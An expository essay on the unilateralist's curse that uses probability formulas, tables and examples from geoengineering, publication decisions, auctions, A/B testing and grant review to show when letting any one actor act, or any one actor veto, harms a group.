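# When letting the most optimistic actor decide does harm, and when letting any actor veto does

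## The two decision rules and the error each one invites

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful actions too often when any one member can act alone. When any one member can block an action, the group instead gives up beneficial actions too often. Both can happen even if every member is careful and wants what is best for everyone, because members judge the action with some error and the decision falls to the most optimistic of them in the first case and the most pessimistic in the second.

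Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a case of each kind, and in both one actor decides the outcome against all the others. In the first, a hypothetical future, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the earth by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost 1° for all of them. The second case, an example of blocking, comes from Norse mythology. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promises to release the beloved god Baldr if everything in the world, alive or dead, will weep for him. Everything does except one giantess, Þökk, so Baldr stays in the underworld.

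### The rules and the quantities

The nations operate under the *any-one rule*, where the action happens if at least one of N actors chooses it. Secrets work this way. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a sports team plans a surprise birthday party for its coach, and one player who thinks it would be more fun to tell the coach beforehand can spoil the surprise. Hel's condition is the *all-must-agree rule*, where the action happens only if all N actors choose it, so each holds a veto. The same rule applies to a cast that cannot rehearse until every member turns up and to a treaty that takes effect only when all its signatories ratify it.

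The *true value* of an action, V, is its net effect on the common good compared with not acting. In the example of the team's secret, V is how much better or worse things go for everyone if the coach knows. None of the players knows V. Each has an *estimate*, which equals V plus a random error. A player who once saw the coach storm out of a surprise dinner may overestimate the value of telling, and one who has only seen the coach in a good mood may underestimate it. The *noise*, σ, is the standard deviation of those errors, roughly how far a typical estimate is from V. It is smaller among players who have known the coach for ten years than among new signings.

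Over the seasons a team has many secrets, some worth telling the coach and some better kept. The *prior mean*, μ, is the average true value of all the actions that come up for decision in this way, and the *spread*, τ, is the standard deviation of those values. If most of the team's secrets are better kept, μ is negative. If some leaks would be harmless and others ruinous, τ is large. The *noise-to-signal ratio*, σ/τ, compares the size of the errors with the real differences in value. At a ratio of 0.1 the players can nearly always tell a good leak from a bad one, but at a ratio of 5 their opinions are little better than chance. *Unilateralist*, a mailing-list message by Sandberg (2012), describes a version of the model with a ratio of one. The true value and the noise follow bell curves of the same width, and everyone receives the true value as soon as any one agent acts.

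A *naive actor* acts exactly when their own estimate is above zero. For example, a naive player who thinks telling would be better on balance will tell, without considering why the others have kept quiet. A *wrong action* is a harmful action that goes ahead, and a *missed action* is a beneficial one that does not. An actor is *decisive* when their choice changes the outcome, given what the others do. The player who talks is decisive only if nobody else talks, and the cast member who stays at home is decisive only if everyone else turns up. The benchmark for both rules is the *perfect-knowledge payoff*, the average value a group would obtain by taking exactly the beneficial actions. For the team, that would mean revealing only the secrets that the coach was better off knowing. When true values follow a bell curve with μ = 0 and τ = 1, this payoff is about 0.40 per possible action.

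### Why unbiased estimates give a biased outcome

Suppose five scientists have made a finding whose publication would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Any one of them can publish it. They have also co-written a paper on a useful result, worth +1, which the journal will print only if all five approve. In the invented numbers below, each scientist's error in estimating value is the same for both papers, and the five scientists' errors average zero.

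| Scientist | Error | Estimate of the harmful finding (V = −1) | Estimate of the useful result (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| D | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| E | +1.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Average | 0.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

The group's average estimate of the harmful finding matches the true value, and four of the five actors would not publish it. But E's estimate is above zero, so E publishes, and everyone bears a loss of 1. The group is also right about the useful result, both on average and by four to one, but A's estimate is slightly negative, so A vetoes the paper and everyone forgoes a gain of 1. Swapping the rules would prevent both mistakes, since any of the four opponents could veto the harmful paper and any of the four supporters could publish the useful one.

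The scientists in this example don't lean towards or against publishing, so the bias comes from how each rule picks the person who decides. The any-one rule gives the decision to the scientist with the highest estimate, and a high estimate is partly a sign of overestimation. The all-must-agree rule gives it to the one with the lowest, which is partly a sign of underestimation. If the group instead chose one scientist by lot before anyone had formed an opinion, that person's errors would cancel over many decisions. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point with an arbitrary norm under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. Height is unrelated to error, so this norm doesn't bias the group in either direction.

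If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of two estimates lies on average 0.56σ above the truth, the highest of five 1.16σ, and the highest of twenty, the number of nations in the aerosol case, 1.87σ. The lowest estimate lies on average just as far below. The average of twenty estimates typically misses by only about 0.22σ. Adding judges therefore makes the average more accurate but pushes the extremes further from the truth. For this reason, Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as in a sense the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that the majority verdict of independent judges becomes more reliable as their number grows, provided each is right more often than not.

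An overestimate does harm only when it pushes someone's estimate above zero. E's error of +1.3 turned a true value of −1 into an estimate of +0.3, but if the true value had been −3, the same error would have left the estimate below zero. How often an estimate crosses zero depends on V, σ and the number of actors. For instance, when V is one σ below zero, a lone naive actor goes ahead 16 percent of the time, while at least one of five goes ahead 58 percent of the time.

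### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Economists knew about this error in auctions long before anyone applied the idea to decisions about the common good. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who wrote in 1971 about bidding for drilling rights. A tract holds the same amount of oil whoever drills it, but each company bids based on its own experts' estimate of that amount. The company with the highest estimate tends to win and to pay too much.

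The winner's curse can occur even when people's guesses run low. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, had 419 business students bid in groups of 4 to 26 for lots of coins and paper clips, each lot worth $8.00. The average estimate was $5.13, more than a third too low, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. The curse is only a tendency, since the typical winning bid stayed below $8.00 in 22 of the 48 auctions, though it went above $9.00 in 23.

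The optimizer's curse concerns a single decision-maker with several options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. If three options are equally good and σ is 1, the shortfall is 0.85 on average, which is the average error in the highest of three estimates. The shortfall shrinks as the differences between the options grow. In the corrected simulation results from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, it is 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. Noise is less likely to determine which option looks best when the real differences are large, and the noise-to-signal ratio matters to groups for a similar reason.

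All three curses come from acting on the most favourable of several noisy estimates. The unilateralist's curse differs in that the actors want the same thing and a mistake harms everyone. When an oil company overpays, it bears the loss itself and the seller gains the same amount. The nineteen nations that judged the aerosols correctly suffer from the twentieth nation's mistake, and nobody gains what they lose. In the optimizer's curse, the actor has one estimate for each of several options, whereas the scientists have five estimates of a single quantity and could in principle pool them.

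Thaler also distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. The winner may lose money because the bid exceeds the value, or may only be disappointed because the value is lower than estimated. Under the any-one rule, the group is harmed only in the equivalent of the first case, when someone takes an action that does more harm than good. If any of the five scientists could publish the useful result, E might publish it expecting a benefit of 2.3 and see a benefit of 1. E would be disappointed, but everyone would still be better off.

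The term "unilateralist's curse" dates from 2012 at the latest, when it appeared in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report was written as an addendum to a paper still in preparation, and it already described both rules. The most optimistic agent decides when anyone can act alone, and the most pessimistic decides when the group needs unanimity. The main paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), came out as a working paper and then in a journal in 2016. The journal version uses the name for both rules and treats spoiling an action as formally equivalent to taking one, with the sign reversed.

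Some later writing uses the term more loosely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, where the side that most fears a catastrophe has the most reason to hurry if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. That result comes from competition for a winner-takes-all prize, whereas the term originally described actors who aren't competing and only disagree about what would be best.

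### What the model assumes

Bostrom and colleagues' model, in its simplest form, rests on four assumptions.

- **One shared action.** There is a single action, its value is the same whoever takes it, and a second actor who also takes it adds nothing. Auction theorists call the corresponding idea a common value; the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives the example of a raw diamond whose worth to any dealer depends only on what the cut stones will fetch.
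- **One shared goal.** Every actor wants the action to happen if V is above zero and not otherwise. The 2013 working paper leaves open what the common good consists in, and allows that fairness in how people share in it may count as well as the total. Baldr's story fits the all-must-agree rule but perhaps not this assumption. The medieval text, in the University of Cambridge's *Gylfaginning*, reports a suspicion that the giantess was the god Loki in disguise, who had done more evil among the gods than anyone. A veto cast out of malice is a different problem from a veto cast in error.
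- **Independent errors.** One actor's error carries no information about another's, the errors average zero, and σ is the same for all. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote to the working paper that real actors are likely to have overlapping information and different starting beliefs. They also set optimism apart from the curse: if everyone's estimates run high, even a lone actor will take too many harmful actions, with no help from the number of actors.
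- **Simultaneous choices.** Each actor chooses once, without hearing the others' estimates or seeing what they do. Armstrong's version likewise rules out communication. In the aerosol case this is a strong assumption, because a nation that knew of nineteen refusals would have good reason to doubt its own sums.

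## How the loss varies with an action's true value

How often the any-one rule lets a harmful action through depends on how harmful the action is. To see which harmful actions do the most damage, we can hold V fixed and let only the errors vary, as if the five scientists faced the same finding thousands of times and made fresh errors each time. Averaging over a mix of good and bad actions is a further step.

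### The chance that somebody acts

A naive actor holds back when their error is at most −V. If a finding has a true value of −1, for example, a scientist keeps quiet unless their error is above +1.

When errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that one actor holds back is Φ(−V/σ). Φ(x) is the normal distribution's cumulative probability, the share of the bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.841 and Φ(2) is 0.977.

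Nothing happens only if all N actors hold back. Their errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that nobody acts is Φ(−V/σ)^N. The chance that at least one naive actor acts is therefore

1 − Φ(−V/σ)^N

Bostrom and colleagues give the same formula in a more general form that works for any distribution of errors. When V = −1 and σ = 1, it yields these chances:

| Number of actors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
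|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody acts | 0.159 | 0.292 | 0.404 | 0.499 | 0.578 | 0.822 |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance passes 50 percent at four actors. It is actually just under 50 percent with four actors and above it with five, but this small error doesn't affect their argument.

The first few actors add the most risk. Going from one actor to two adds 13 percentage points, while going from nine to ten adds about 3. But the chance keeps rising, and in a note to the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that it approaches certainty as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and V is so low that even the largest possible error couldn't make the action look worthwhile.

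How quickly it rises depends heavily on V. For an action one σ below zero, five actors are enough to make it more likely than not that somebody acts. At two σ below zero it takes 31 actors, and at three σ it takes 514. Even 514 actors may be realistic. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that most cities, not only countries, could probably afford to cool the earth with sulfate aerosols. If so, there are enough potential actors for somebody to try it even if it is a clearly bad idea. Armstrong doubts that a city would go ahead over the objections of the rest of the world, because countries have long experience of negotiating over problems like pollution, and negotiation makes them share their estimates, which the formula assumes they don't do.

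### The worst case is neither the mildest nor the most harmful action

How often a group makes mistakes matters less than how much harm they do. For choices between two treatments, *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) shows that methods based only on the frequency of errors generally lead to worse decisions when the aim is to keep the largest expected loss small.

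The expected loss from a harmful action is the harm it would do multiplied by the chance that somebody takes it. The results below are for five actors and for one, with σ = 1.

| True value (V) | Chance that one of five acts | Expected loss, five actors | Expected loss, one actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| −1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| −1.5 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
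| −2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

As V falls below zero, the expected loss rises and then falls. When V is −0.25, at least one of the five scientists will almost certainly publish, but publication does little harm. When V is −3, publication would do twelve times as much harm, but a scientist would have to overestimate its value by more than three standard deviations to think it a good idea, and the chance that any of the five will do so is less than 1 percent. The expected loss is greatest in between, where the harm is substantial but somebody can still easily miss it. For five actors it peaks at 0.58, when V is almost exactly one σ below zero.

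A single actor's loss peaks lower, at about 0.17, when the action's true value is 0.75σ below zero. The same number is familiar from the economics of policy decisions. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (Ishihara and Kitagawa, 2021) considers a planner deciding whether to adopt a policy, such as a job training programme, using only studies of similar policies elsewhere. If the planner combines the studies into one unbiased estimate and adopts the policy whenever that estimate is positive, the largest expected loss is about 0.17 times the estimate's standard deviation.

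The formula also covers a planner whose estimate may be biased. For a single actor whose estimates run one σ too high on average, it gives a peak loss of 0.51, so such an actor can do nearly as much damage as five unbiased actors.

Adding naive actors raises the peak loss and moves it further from V = 0. The peak is 0.85 at V = −1.17 with ten actors, and 1.14 at V = −1.39 with twenty. The peak loss with twenty actors is almost seven times that with one.

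The group loses most on actions that are moderately harmful relative to the errors people make in judging them. If the true value V is exactly zero, at least one of five actors goes ahead 97 percent of the time, but nobody is worse off. If V is far enough below zero, hardly anyone goes ahead. People often say that the curse occurs when V is near or below zero, which is right about how often the group errs but not about how much it loses.

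A safeguard that makes an action less harmful can therefore increase the expected loss. Suppose the five scientists find a way to halve the harm from publishing a finding, so that V goes from −2 to −1, but their estimates stay as noisy as before. The expected loss rises from 0.22 to 0.58, because at least one of them is now much more likely to find publication acceptable. Bostrom and colleagues say that the problem is milder for actions that people can undo, although undoing them takes resources and the damage may come before anyone notices. The table suggests that this isn't always so, because being able to undo an action makes it less harmful but can also make someone more likely to take it.

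### Why beneficial actions are nearly safe

For an action with a positive value, the expected loss is the benefit multiplied by the chance that everyone holds back, or V × Φ(−V/σ)^N. With five actors, σ = 1 and V = +0.5, each actor wrongly holds back 31 percent of the time, but all five do so only 0.28 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.0014. At V = −0.5, the expected loss is 0.42, about three hundred times as much.

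The actors are no better at judging good actions than bad ones. The chance that at least one of the five gets the sign of V wrong is 58 percent whether V is +1 or −1. But as Bostrom and colleagues explain in their working paper, one actor's error is enough to bring about a harmful action, while the group misses a beneficial one only if every actor errs on the side of caution. When V is +1, that happens about once in ten thousand times.

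When V is positive, the expected loss for five actors never goes above 0.003. It peaks at about V = +0.2, where the action hardly matters anyway. At V = +0.5, a lone actor's expected loss is 0.15, the same as at V = −0.5, because one person misses good actions as often as they take equally bad ones. Adding four more people who can act reduces the loss at V = +0.5 by 99 percent. This advantage of the any-one rule has to be weighed against the harm it does when V is negative.

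### What happens when the estimates get noisier

Noise enters the formula only through V/σ, the number of standard deviations between the true value and zero. An action with V = −2 is as likely to go ahead when σ = 2 as one with V = −1 when σ = 1, but it does twice the harm. Doubling the noise therefore doubles the peak loss and puts it twice as far below zero. For five actors, the peak goes from 0.58 at V = −0.98 to 1.16 at V = −1.96 as σ rises from 1 to 2.

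For any particular harmful action, more noise means a greater loss. If V = −1, the chance that at least one of five naive actors goes ahead is 11 percent when σ is 0.5, 58 percent when σ is 1 and 84 percent when σ is 2. The chance can't go above 97 percent, the figure for five people who each decide by tossing a coin.

By the same scaling, the safeguard in the scientists' example would work as intended if it halved the errors as well as the harm, perhaps because the scientists were mostly unsure about the part of the harm that it removed. V/σ would then stay at −2, so publication would be no more likely than before, and the expected loss would fall by half, from 0.22 to 0.11.

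Reducing errors can help a lot even when no one can reduce the number of actors. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, gives the example of ten organisations with the same goals, each of which correctly judges 90 percent of difficult cases. The chance that none of them wrongly goes ahead with a harmful campaign is only about 35 percent. If having people inside and outside each organisation look for flaws in its reasoning lowers the error rate from 10 percent to 3 percent, that chance rises to 74 percent. The percentages are invented, but the example gives a sense of how much the organisations would have to improve. If errors follow a bell curve, each would have to reduce the noise in its judgements by about a third.

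Noise is likely to be greatest for rare disasters. Armstrong gives the example of experiments that alter flu viruses, where a virus might escape from the laboratory or a terrorist might use the published methods. There is little data on such events, so estimates depend mostly on people's models of what could happen. Different actors then reach very different views, which Armstrong says makes the curse worse. In the terms used here, σ is large, so an action has to be much more harmful before everybody can see that it is harmful. The same harm might be three standard deviations below zero in a well-understood field but only one below zero in a new field, which is close to where the expected loss is greatest. Wide disagreement is only a rough guide to σ, however, since errors that everyone shares don't show up as disagreement.

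### Obvious disasters and the shape of the errors

In the model, groups almost never take extremely harmful actions. With five actors and σ = 1, the chance that someone takes an action with V = −5 is about one in 700,000. This reassuring result depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extraordinarily rare.

Large errors are often more common than a bell curve predicts. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and tests in which several laboratories measured the same thing. If the stated uncertainties were accurate and errors followed a bell curve, fewer than one in a million pairs of measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. In the medical data 2 percent of pairs did, and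 in the comparisons between laboratories 12 percent did. Bailey found that curves with much thicker tails fitted the data far better.

Some of these large errors came from causes that nobody had thought of. At the Large Electron Positron collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, stray currents from local electric trains disturbed the magnetic field and affected measurements of a particle's mass, which physicists took years to discover. A scientist deciding whether to publish could similarly overlook the main way a finding could do harm, and their estimate might then be wrong by far more than the usual differences of opinion would suggest.

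The next table shows how much this could matter. The heavy-tailed errors follow a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is close to the curves Bailey fitted. It is about as wide in the middle as the bell curve, but its tails are much thicker. Both columns give the expected loss for five naive actors.

| True value (V) | Bell-curve errors (σ = 1) | Heavy-tailed errors (scale 1) |
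|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| −3 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| −5 | less than 0.0001 | 0.45 |
| −10 | practically zero | 0.24 |

For mildly harmful actions, the shape of the errors makes little difference. But with heavy tails, the loss at V = −3 is about thirty times as large, and at V = −5 somebody goes ahead 9 percent of the time. The loss still peaks, but at a more negative V, and then falls slowly. Bailey describes many of the measured distributions as almost Cauchy, a shape with even heavier tails. If errors were exactly Cauchy, the expected loss for five actors would keep rising towards about 1.6 as V became more negative, because the growing harm would outweigh the falling chance that somebody acts.

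It is hard to know how far this carries over to judgements about the common good. Bailey studied measurements, where part of the problem was that researchers had understated their uncertainty. Researchers also check surprising results, and those checks catch large errors more easily than small ones. People might likewise look harder at a proposal that could be disastrous, although an actor who has missed the danger has the least reason to do so. If this scrutiny ruled out errors above a certain size, the worst actions would never go ahead, however many actors there were.

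## When acting on the highest estimate is worse than never acting

Five naive actors do more damage than one when an action is harmful, but they almost never miss a beneficial one. Whether the any-one rule helps or hurts a group therefore depends on the mix of actions it faces. Suppose the five scientists make many findings over their careers, whose true values follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread τ, and any of the five can publish each finding. The average payoff is what everyone gains or loses per finding, counting zero when nobody publishes. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues write down a similar average to work out how cautious each actor should be, but they compare the rules at one true value at a time.

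### Three things that "harm" can mean

Someone who says that the any-one rule does harm may mean that it falls short of the perfect-knowledge payoff. Every rule that relies on fallible estimates does, so this is only a weak objection to the any-one rule in particular. They may also mean that the group does worse than a single actor would, such as one scientist chosen by lot. In that case the harm comes from leaving more than one actor free to act, and having one free actor may still be better than having none.

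The most serious criticism of acting on the highest estimate is that the group can do worse than if nobody ever acted. Never acting has a payoff of zero, so this happens when the group's average payoff is negative, and a complete ban would then be an improvement. Below, *net harm* refers only to this case.

Internet companies use the same scoring when they decide whether to launch a new feature. They run A/B tests, which show the feature to a random group of users and compare that group with the rest. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg and Johndrow, 2017) scores a launch by its true effect on revenue, positive or negative, and a decision not to launch as zero.

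### What indiscriminate action brings and what judgement adds

Let "act" equal 1 if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't. The payoff is then V multiplied by this number. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. So for any rule,

average payoff = μ × P(act) + Cov(V, act)

The first term is what the group would get by acting just as often but picking the actions at random. The second is what judgement adds, which equals the share of actions that go ahead multiplied by how much better those actions are than average.

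For example, when μ = −0.5 and σ = τ = 1, five naive scientists under the any-one rule publish 71 percent of their findings. If they picked these at random, they would lose an average of 0.354 per finding, published or not. Because they use their judgement, the findings they publish have an average value of −0.09, which is 0.41 better than the average finding. Over 71 percent of findings, that gains 0.289 per finding. This recovers most of that loss but doesn't fully make up for publishing so much, so the payoff is −0.065.

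Under the any-one rule, the second term is never negative. The better an action is, the smaller the error needed for someone to take it, so good actions go ahead at least as often as bad ones.

As N grows, however, P(act) approaches 1, because someone in a large enough group will overestimate the value of almost any action. The covariance then shrinks to zero, since a group that does nearly everything can't do good things much more often than bad ones. The average payoff therefore approaches μ, which is what the group would get by acting every time without making any estimates.

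If μ is zero or more, the any-one rule never does net harm, however many actors there are and however noisy their estimates, because neither term can be negative. This result doesn't require bell curves or independent errors, but it does require that people don't overestimate the worst actions more than the others. If the most dangerous findings were also the ones whose dangers were easiest to overlook, the second term could be negative.

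If μ is negative, the any-one rule does net harm once there are enough actors. With σ = τ = 1, it takes about 23 actors when μ is −0.1, 8 when μ is −0.25 and 4 when μ is −0.5. When μ is below about −0.87, one actor is enough. This result depends on the errors being independent and having no upper limit. If all the actors made the same error, a hundred of them would do no more harm than one.

The first result bears on an objection that Bostrom and colleagues raise against their own proposal to restrain people from acting alone, which is that many mavericks and dissidents seem to have done the world good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the curse can matter even if acting alone has been beneficial on the whole, perhaps because something else, such as too much deference to authority, held people back. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the average action that came up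 was neutral or good. The freedom to act alone would then have been a net benefit even if nothing else had held people back, though the group could have done better under another rule.

### When the average action is neutral

For one actor and μ = 0, the average payoff is 0.399 × τ²/√(τ² + σ²), which is 0.282 when σ = τ = 1. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen, 2025) uses this formula, in different notation, to compare rules for launching features at Amazon. If five actors average their estimates, σ²/5 replaces σ² in the formula. The table compares these payoffs with those of other arrangements.

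| Who decides (μ = 0, σ = τ = 1) | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Someone with perfect knowledge | 0.399 |
| Five actors, by averaging their estimates | 0.364 |
| Five actors, by majority | 0.352 |
| One actor | 0.282 |
| Any one of two | 0.282 |
| Any one of five | 0.211 |
| Any one of twenty | 0.090 |
| Nobody (never acting) | 0 |

By pooling what they know, the five scientists could earn about nine-tenths of the perfect-knowledge payoff. Under the any-one rule they earn just over half of that payoff, and they would do better to pick one scientist and ignore the other four. But they still earn 0.211 per finding under the rule, whereas a ban on publishing would earn them zero.

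Two actors do exactly as well as one. The second actor changes the outcome only when the first holds back and the second goes ahead, so their estimates must fall on opposite sides of zero. This happens just as often with an action worth +1 as with an action worth −1. When μ is zero, the two kinds of action are equally common, so the second actor adds as much good as harm. A third actor changes the outcome only when the first two hold back and the third goes ahead, which happens more often with bad actions than with good ones, so the payoff falls to 0.257 with three actors.

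When μ is above zero, adding a second actor improves the result. At μ = +0.5, one actor earns 0.584 and two earn 0.619. Five earn 0.588, still slightly more than one, but six earn slightly less than one. When most proposals are good, a few extra actors help because they go ahead with good proposals that the first actor wrongly rejected.

### When the average action is mildly harmful

The picture changes if the average action is half a standard deviation below zero. The next table splits the payoff into its two terms.

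| Actors (μ = −0.5, σ = τ = 1) | P(act) | μ × P(act) | Cov(V, act) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.362 | −0.181 | 0.265 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.517 | −0.259 | 0.308 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.607 | −0.303 | 0.310 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.665 | −0.333 | 0.301 | −0.032 |
| 5 | 0.707 | −0.354 | 0.289 | −0.065 |
| 20 | 0.888 | −0.444 | 0.172 | −0.272 |

(Because of rounding, the terms don't always add up exactly.)

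One actor who is free to act does some good here on balance, even though most of the actions that come up are harmful. With three actors the benefit is almost gone, and with four the group does more harm than good. The fourth actor is as careful and well informed as the others, but the group now takes two-thirds of the actions that come up, when only 31 percent of those that come up are worth taking.

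Judgement adds slightly more with three actors than with one, because three actors find more of the good actions. But the first term falls faster than the second rises, and both terms get worse with more than three actors. With twenty actors, the group is more than halfway to −0.5, the payoff from acting every time.

The harm comes from the rule, not from a lack of knowledge. If the same five actors averaged their estimates and acted when the average was above zero, they would gain 0.166 per action, compared with a maximum of 0.198 with perfect knowledge.

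Auction experiments have found a similar change from gain to loss as groups grow. In one series that Thaler describes, groups of three to five bidders typically made profits, while groups of six or seven lost an average of $0.88 per auction. The larger groups lost money partly because they had more bidders, and partly because those bidders bid more aggressively when they should have become more careful.

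### How much the noise matters

Without noise, all the actors see the true value and take exactly the beneficial actions, so there is no curse and the number of actors makes no difference. When the errors are extremely large, each actor's decision is effectively a coin toss. All N actors decide against acting with probability 2^−N, so the group acts with probability 1 − 2^−N, whatever the value of the action. The covariance is then practically zero, and the average payoff is close to μ × (1 − 2^−N).

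The table shows what happens in between when μ = −0.5 and τ = 1.

| Noise-to-signal ratio (σ/τ) | One actor | Any one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.084 | −0.065 |
| 2 | −0.032 | −0.295 |
| 5 | −0.153 | −0.436 |
| Extremely large | −0.250 | −0.484 |

Five actors start to do net harm at a ratio of about 0.8, and a single naive actor at about 1.7. A lone actor can do net harm by taking noisy estimates at face value when most actions are bad. An actor who knew μ could avoid this by requiring a higher estimate before acting. If μ were zero, more noise would bring every payoff in the table closer to zero but never below it.

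Few people who judge the common good know their own noise-to-signal ratio, but grant reviewing suggests what it might be, because several experts score the same applications. The reviewers' reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications and not from the reviewers, which in the model used here is τ²/(τ² + σ²). *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study of the US National Science Foundation in which the reliability of a single reviewer was between 0.17 and 0.37. Those limits correspond to noise-to-signal ratios of 2.2 and 1.3, and the break-even point for one actor in the table lies between them. If scientists judged the effects of publication no better than these reviewers judged proposals, and μ were −0.5, even one scientist acting alone might do more harm than good.

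The comparison is rough. Reliability measures agreement, so an error that all reviewers share counts as a real difference between applications, and their true ratio could be higher. The group can't solve the problem just by excluding one or two habitual dissenters. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for only about 3 percent of the disagreement. The reviewer furthest from the others on one application was usually not the furthest on the next.

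### Which actions come up for decision

The results above depend on μ and τ, which describe "the actions that come up for decision". For a company that tests hundreds of features a year, these actions are a real collection of cases. Goldberg and Johndrow estimated the true effects of the features that eBay tested in 2016. On average, a feature reduced revenue by 0.02 percent. The spread of the effects, measured near the middle of the distribution, was 0.18 percentage points, and the median noise in a test was 0.30 percentage points.

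Even with data this good, it is far from settled whether letting any team launch a feature would do net harm. Suppose several eBay teams each ran their own test of every feature, and any team could launch it. If true effects followed a bell curve with the mean and spread above, seven naive teams would be enough to do net harm. But Goldberg and Johndrow found that a few features had much larger effects than a bell curve allows. With the heavy-tailed curve they fitted to the data, it would take more than a thousand teams. Nearly every team would recognise the rare disastrous feature, while at least one would always launch the rare excellent one, and these few cases would make up for many small mistakes.

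The collection also changes over time. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, a 2024 paper on such tests, notes that many ideas bring big improvements while a product is new, but most have little effect once the company has optimised it. Old results become a poor guide to new proposals. In the model, τ shrinks, so the noise-to-signal ratio rises if tests don't become more accurate.

Screening proposals in advance has a similar effect. In the grant competition described in *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, reliability was 0.54 in the first round and 0.25 in the second, which only about a third of applicants reached. The noise-to-signal ratio rose from 0.9 to 1.7, though part of the increase may have come from reviewers judging different things in the two rounds. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that several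 studies with low agreement covered only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18 percent, and that agreement was better across the full range.

The same probably happens to decisions about the common good. People carry out the obviously good ideas quickly and don't seriously consider the obviously terrible ones, so the proposals they argue about fall in a narrow band in the middle. Screening may also raise μ by removing bad proposals, which works in the group's favour. Anyone applying the formula has to use the μ and τ of the proposals that remain, not those of every conceivable action.

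There is no such collection for a one-off action. Bostrom and colleagues mention gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a whole wild population and could make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. Somebody deciding whether to release one could compare it with earlier measures against malaria, many of which saved lives, or with earlier releases of new organisms into the wild, such as the European rabbits that a landowner brought to Australia in 1859, which became a pest. Neither comparison is wrong, but the first suggests a positive μ and the second a negative one.

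Statisticians have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The usual method for estimating μ and τ treats all cases as draws from one distribution, and *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) warns that this assumption often fails even for experiments within one company.

We can also interpret μ as a degree of belief, the value that a reasonable person would expect the action to have before hearing any of the actors' estimates. This makes sense for an action that will happen only once, and the formula still works, with an expected payoff instead of a long-run average. But μ must not include the evidence behind the actors' estimates. A scientist who thinks well of a finding after studying it can't use that opinion both as evidence that such findings are usually good and as an independent estimate.

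### Why the prior mean is usually the disputed number

People can partly measure noise by asking several experts the same question and seeing how much their answers differ, and they can often count the actors. To measure μ, they would need to know how past actions turned out and how the actions nobody took would have turned out. Kessler and colleagues point out that even Amazon never observes the true effect of a feature. They therefore split the data from each test in two, using one half to make the decision and the other to score it. This method doesn't work for a gene drive or a dangerous publication, because there is no second set of data to score the decision.

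*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from famous historical cases that people who acted alone have usually done good, but people remember some cases much better than others.

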